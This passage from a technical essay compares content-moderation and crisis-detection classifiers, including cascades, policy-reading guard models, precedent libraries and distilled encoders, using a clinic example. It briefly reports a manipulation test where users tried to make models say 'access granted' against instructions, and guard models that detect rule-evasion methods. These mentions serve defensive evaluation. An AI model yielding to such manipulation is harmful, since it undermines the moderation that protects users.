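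The operator of a cascade can run a cheaper partial check by sending the second model a random sample of the messages that the first model cleared. In the clinic example, the encoder clears 90,000 messages a day, ten of which are crises. Sending 1% of these messages to Claude would cost under $3 a day. In a month, the sample would contain about three of the missed crises, and Claude would flag most of them along with about 270 false alarms, which a nurse could read in nine hours. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they could reveal a pattern such as DoorDash's abbreviations. The check wouldn't find messages that both models misclassify.

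Abandoned projects are even harder to find than missed cases, because a company that tests a classifier and drops it after disappointing results has little reason to tell anyone. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) looked for abandoned AI systems in a public repository of AI incidents and found that many entries concern systems already in use, because the repository depends on public reports. The study also surveyed people who build AI systems.

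Pereira's 2025 article does include one such failure. For two weeks, DoorDash sent every image in its chats to an outside image-checking service without acting on the results. Staff then reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the unflagged ones, found too many false alarms, and chose a different model. None of the companies described here reports replacing a fine-tuned classifier with a prompted model, or abandoning a cascade because its first stage missed too much, so their accounts can't show how often either happens.

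## Tests with few labels or changing rules

Airbnb trained its classifier on hundreds of thousands of examples of a single rule. A clinic that has just opened or changed its definition of a crisis may have fewer than a hundred examples. A larger model that follows written instructions should have its greatest advantage in such cases.

### Models that read the policy

An ordinary encoder never receives the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open generative models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model receives a written policy with each item, writes a chain of thought applying the policy to the item, and then gives a verdict. Because the policy is part of the input, changing the rules requires no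 retraining.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it was right for every policy.

| Model | Texts with every policy right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
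| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% |

The scores look poor partly because the scoring is strict. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were unrelated, a score of 46.3% would mean the 120b model applied each one correctly about 92.6% of the time, compared with 91.9% for GPT-5. Training on policies clearly helped the gpt-oss models, but their lead over GPT-5 is small, and OpenAI doesn't report how many texts were in the test. It also doesn't say whether the models had been trained on the policies in the test, so the results can't show how well they would follow a policy written by a clinic.

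OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and takes too much computing to run on all of a platform's content. The company uses a cascade, in which small classifiers choose which content goes to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of its launches.

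New kinds of harm are the strongest case for such a model, because nobody has labelled examples of them yet. OpenAI often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks. OpenAI says the approach works especially well for emerging harms and where examples are scarce, but gives no test results for either.

The model's chain of thought can contain made-up content, including wording that doesn't match the policy, so a reviewer at a clinic can't take it as proof that the model applied the rule. The smaller model is also fairly easy to manipulate. In a chat test where users tried to make models say "access granted" against their instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b passed 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because it doesn't recommend the model for chatting with users, but a moderation system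 also reads text from users, some of whom want to evade it.

### Changing the rule and keeping the text

The most direct test of whether a model relies on its policy is to change the policy and keep the text the same. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *AdaGuard* from records of AI agents at work, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. In some examples they changed a permission, a threshold or an exception but kept the same record, so emailing a document might be acceptable under one policy and a violation under another. In others they kept the policy and changed what the agent did.

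They then trained AdaGuard, a family of generative guard models that write an analysis and then list the broken rules. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter version with other guards on this test and on DynaBench, a test from the developers of a rival guard, DynaGuard. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

| Model | What it reads | Accuracy, AdaGuard's test | Accuracy, DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
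| AdaGuard-4B | the user's policy | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | the user's policy | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | the user's policy | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | mainly its own fixed categories | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| Laya, an encoder | a question and its options | 54.4% | 50.5% |

Qwen3Guard caught only 26% of the violations on AdaGuard's test and 2% on DynaBench, presumably because most of those violations broke a local rule without being harmful in the usual sense. A guard with fixed categories can do its own task very well and still miss most violations of local rules. Some fixed guards allow small changes. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), users of Llama Guard can switch off a category, but restructuring the categories requires retraining.

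AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did best on their own developers' test. AdaGuard had trained on nearly 11,000 examples built the same way as its test, so part of its lead comes from familiarity with the format. A clinic's policy would resemble neither test, and the models' scores on it could be closer to the lower figures.

Laya's result may be due to its input limit. Khan and Misri (2026) explain in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* that Laya cuts its input to 512 tokens and reserves 192 of them for the question and options. A policy with dozens of rules wouldn't fit.

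Several other guards from 2026 try to apply policies without the delay of a long chain of thought. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the reasoning into ten internal steps, much as CoLaGuard does. Its 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests with changing policies and ran about 11 times as fast as a reasoning model of the same size. *SingGuard* (2026), which also handles images, has a mode that gives a quick verdict and continues reasoning only if its confidence is low. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree, picks the relevant branch, and judges the case under that policy alone, so if it picks the wrong branch, it applies the wrong rule. It picked the right branch in 93.1% of cases, and the two steps took 240 milliseconds on average.

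### Editing precedents instead of retraining

A November 2026 method keeps the policy in a library of past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, developed it for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and call it CaseLaw. It classifies a post in four steps:

1. A model called NoteCap condenses the post into its topic, its main claim and its most suspicious passages, which it copies word for word.
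2. An encoding model turns this summary into a vector.
3. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of labelled posts.
4. Each of those cases votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the post. The label with the most votes wins.

If none of the cases is similar enough, the post goes to a person, so the system can handle some new kinds of harm. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing the models. A clinic that decided to count passive wishes to die could relabel old messages like "I'm tired of being alive", and similar new messages would then get the new label.

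Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A policy revision then added exemptions that changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels.

| Method | Original policy: precision / recall | Revised policy: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, prompted with the policy | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
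| Qwen3.5-35B, fine-tuned | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

The comparison after the revision seems unfair to the fine-tuned model. If it kept its old recall on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same and got all the others wrong, it would score about 61%. It scored 65.6%, which suggests that the researchers never retrained it on the new labels, while CaseLaw's library contained them. A retrained model might have recovered most of the loss. CaseLaw removes the need for retraining but not for relabelling, which would have covered about 8,000 of the 40,000 training posts.

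Editing a library has one clear advantage over retraining, which can change decisions unrelated to the new rule. Khan and Misri trained Laya four times on the same data with different random seeds. All four versions were 86.8 to 86.9% accurate, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 9.5% of the test items. Relabelling a precedent in the library affects only posts that resemble it, and a moderator can read the cases that decided a verdict.

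The prompted model, Qwen3.5-35B, had the policy in its prompt but did much worse than a model apparently trained on outdated labels. This is a reason for caution about relying on written policies. Qwen3.5-35B is a mid-sized open model, and a leading one would probably do better, but these rules depended on sarcasm and implied hostility, which are hard to define in writing.

### Accuracy by number of labels

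With very few labels, prompting a model can be much more accurate than training a classifier. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compared a decision model, prompted with labelled examples, with classifiers trained on five examples per class. On tweets and consumer complaints, the prompted model was 74.1% accurate, compared with 57.4% for a logistic regression on an encoder's vectors and 53.4% for a fine-tuned MiniLM, a very small encoder. In another run from the same study, the gap ranged from a 5.5-point lead for the prompted model on complaints to a 1.2-point lead for MiniLM on tweets.

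The point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting depends on the task and on how much effort goes into the prompt.

| Labels | Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per class | small encoder against a prompt with examples | prompt ahead by 20.7 points | *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* |
| 10 per class | small encoder against GPT-4 | encoder ahead on topics, GPT-4 ahead on sentiment | Vajjala and Shimangaud |
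| 500 in total | encoders against an optimised prompt | encoders closed 59% of the gap to the published model, the prompt 72% | Šuppa and Kopčan |
| Tens of thousands | classifiers against gpt-oss-safeguard | classifiers can still do better | OpenAI |

When labels follow unstated rules, an encoder can outperform a generative model with a simple prompt after training on between ten examples per class and a few hundred in total. When labels have a plain meaning, such as sentiment, the encoder may need thousands of examples or never outperform the prompted model. Using the same labels to improve the prompt costs little and raises the number of examples the encoder needs. In Šuppa and Kopčan's study, a typical automated search for better questions cost $1.66 and didn't require users to have their own GPU.

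The number of possible answers also matters. Without any labelled examples, Jev matched the published model on five of the six test sets with two possible answers and on none of the five with more than 300. Prompting is therefore most likely to work on a yes/no question, such as one about a crisis, if the clinic can state its rule.

Small prompted models lose their advantage sooner as labels accumulate, at least on tables of business data. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) compared small, cheap language models with older statistical methods trained on labeled data, using 18 datasets. With the available labels, the trained model won in 86% of cases, and it typically needed only about 6% of those labels to win. The study recommends prompting as a stopgap while the first labels come in.

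Fine-tuning a generative model is another way to use scarce labels. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, fine-tuned two models to recognise how passages relate to each other, for example whether one gives the cause of the other. The data covered 38 collections of text in 16 languages, with 17 possible labels. The generative model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 71.3% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for the encoder part of mT5, an older multilingual model.

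Ju and colleagues conclude that the generative model's advantage shrinks as the amount of training data grows, but their figures support this only weakly. The table covers most of the collections whose size they discuss.

| Collection | Size in tokens | Qwen3-4B | mT5 encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 14,600 | 52.70% | 51.35% | +1.35 |
| Dutch | 24,900 | 68.62% | 53.85% | +14.77 |
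| French | 32,700 | 60.39% | 52.82% | +7.57 |
| Basque | 45,700 | 54.64% | 55.67% | −1.03 |
| Persian | 67,000 | 60.47% | 57.77% | +2.70 |
| Thai | 256,000 | 96.73% | 96.80% | −0.07 |
| Turkish | 496,000 | 64.13% | 65.08% | −0.95 |
| English (Penn Discourse Treebank) | 1,170,000 | 83.77% | 77.32% | +6.45 |

The gap is almost absent in the smallest collection and substantial in the largest. The result also doesn't separate the effect of architecture from those of age and size, because Qwen3 is several years newer than mT5 and the researchers used only part of mT5's 3.7 billion parameters. Like Šuppa and Kopčan's results, it still supports fine-tuning a recent generative model when a clinic has a few hundred labels and a GPU.

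### Long inputs, combined conditions and replies

Chegini and colleagues found that written reasoning raises accuracy when a judgement involves arithmetic or several facts. Ju and colleagues found that lengthening the input with the surrounding sentences often made the encoder worse but helped the generative model, usually by about 3 points and by up to 20 on one Polish collection.

A prompted model isn't always better on long documents. In one task from Šuppa and Kopčan's study, models assigned each sentence of a legal document to one of seven classes. Jev had the whole document for context and reached a macro F1 of 52, while the published model, trained on labelled documents, reached 77. On a similar task with medical abstracts, the two tied at 90.8. A clinic with long records should therefore try an encoder that accepts long inputs before concluding that it needs a larger model.

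An encoder can label messages but can't write replies, so a clinic that wants a draft answer to each flagged message needs a generative model for that step. Even gpt-oss-safeguard isn't meant to do both jobs, since OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss models for talking to users. None of the studies here compared one model that both labels and answers messages with two separate models.

### Encoders that read label names

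A schema-conditioned encoder gives a small model some of the same flexibility. The clearest example is GLiGuard, a guard model with 0.3 billion parameters that Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues released in May 2026. Its input contains the name of a task, such as "prompt safety classification", then the possible labels, each with a marker in front, and then the text to be checked. Attention runs in both directions across the whole input, so the vector at each label's marker takes in information from the text and the other labels. A small network then turns each vector into a score.

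An ordinary classifier has a fixed column of weights for each label, so adding a label requires new weights. GLiGuard uses the same small network for all labels, and a user can add or remove tasks by editing the input. In one pass, it can identify whether a message is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it involves, whether it uses one of 11 methods for getting around an AI system's rules, and whether the AI refused.

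GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7 on five sets of users' prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six generative guards, which has 7 billion parameters. On four sets of AI replies, GLiGuard scored 82.7 and the best generative guard scored 84.1. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the rule for combining GLiGuard's outputs based on its results on these same test sets. The simplest rule would have scored 87.0 on prompts, so choosing the rule this way had a small effect.

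GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds for a short text, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. Much of that difference comes from how many words each model writes. ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters but answers with a single word, took 85 milliseconds.

Its mistakes show why a clinic couldn't use it unchanged. It flagged harmless messages that contained alarming words, such as "Like a gun?" Zaratiana and colleagues examined the messages it missed in OpenAI's moderation set and found that all of them were first-person accounts of injury or self-harm. They consider "safe" a defensible answer because the writers weren't asking for anything harmful, but these messages are among the most important for a crisis detector to catch.

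It is unknown whether a new label description would fix this, because Zaratiana and colleagues leave tests with other sets of labels to future work. The similarly named *GLiNER Guard*, by a different team, provides some evidence. Its developers tested three versions on two tasks outside the models' safety training: identifying sentiment and identifying the purpose of bank customers' queries. The table gives accuracy without any training on those tasks.

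| Model | Parameters | Sentiment (2 labels) | Bank queries (77 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% | 1% |
| GLiNER Guard, labels read separately from the text | 145 million | 50% | 1% |
| GLiNER Guard, labels read with the text | 147 million | 62% | 8% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 209 million | 74% | 59% |
| GLiNER2, the model that Omni started from | 209 million | 86% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | – | 94% | 78% |

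The two compact versions are nearly useless with labels they haven't trained on, even though they take the label names as input. Omni does much better because it started from a model that had trained on many kinds of task, but the safety training lowered its score by 11 to 12 points. The flexibility therefore seems to come more from varied training than from the input format. A clinic that adds a label to such a model needs to test the model as if it were a new classifier.

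GLiNER Guard can also find personal data, which an ordinary classifier can't do because it only labels whole texts. It scores short stretches of text against descriptions such as "person" or "street". In a test on invented Russian messages, the 147-million-parameter version, together with software that merged the fragments it found, reached an F1 of 75.7 for names and 65.9 for addresses. Simple pattern-matching rules handled phone and card numbers. A clinic could use such a model to remove names before sending flagged messages to a commercial provider, but at this accuracy many names would probably get through.

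Larger models still score higher on the safety tests. Omni averaged 76.9, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b averaged 83.3 and the best 8-billion-parameter guard averaged 86.4. The gap was widest on AI replies and on other languages. GLiNER Guard was also trained on inputs of at most 384 tokens.

### Training on machine-made labels

In distillation, a large model produces the training data for a small one. A company can use the large model while the rules are new, then switch to the small one, which is cheaper to run. LinkedIn, for example, went from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 0.6-billion-parameter one, which needs about a twelfth of the computation per token.

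Khan and Misri measured how many machine-made examples an encoder needs. They had Qwen3.8-27B write short messages to fit given answers, such as requests that belong to a certain department. The same model then labelled each message without being given the intended answer, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages whose label matched that answer. They fine-tuned Laya, which has 395 million parameters, on up to 2,818 of these examples and tested it on 1,065 others. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression on counts of words and letter sequences.

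| Training examples | Laya | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

Laya's advantage comes from what it can do before any training on the task, and that advantage almost disappears once there are a few thousand training examples. On messages in several languages, the logistic regression ended up ahead, 78% to 75%. With 143 examples, training for 54 passes through the data instead of 4 raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and tripled the calibration error from 6.7% to 20.6%.

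Khan and Misri also replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones.

| Wrong labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, always swapped for the most easily confused label | −7.4 points |

Consistent labelling mistakes did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same rate. Khan and Misri estimate that 2,818 examples with 20% of the labels consistently wrong were worth about 455 correctly labelled ones. A large model's errors are likely to be consistent, because it tends to mislabel similar messages in the same way. Wrong labels also made Laya underconfident, so a clinic that trains on machine-made labels should set its threshold using messages that people have labelled.

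Distillation appeals to a clinic mainly because a large model can search for rare cases. At the earlier price, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could label 100,000 messages for about $304, while clinicians would charge $100,000. But at the recall of 90% and false-positive rate of 1% used earlier, 995 of the 1,445 messages it labelled as crises would be harmless. About 1% of all the labels would be wrong, but most of the encoder's examples of a crisis would be false. Clinicians could correct these by checking the flagged messages, which would take 24 hours and cost $1,445.

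They would not see the 50 crises that Claude had labelled harmless. The encoder would learn to miss similar messages, and if Claude had also labelled the test set, the test would not reveal the error. On that test set, an encoder that copied Claude perfectly would have a measured recall of 100%, although its real recall would be 90%.

A second model can reveal some of these errors. When Khan and Misri had a model from another family label their test set, it disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. But two models can still make the same mistake. No person had labelled any of the data, so the accuracy figures above measure agreement with Qwen. To find the inherited errors, people have to label the test messages without seeing the model's answers. In the 20,000 random messages the clinic needs to measure recall, they would find about 100 crises, including about ten that Claude had missed.
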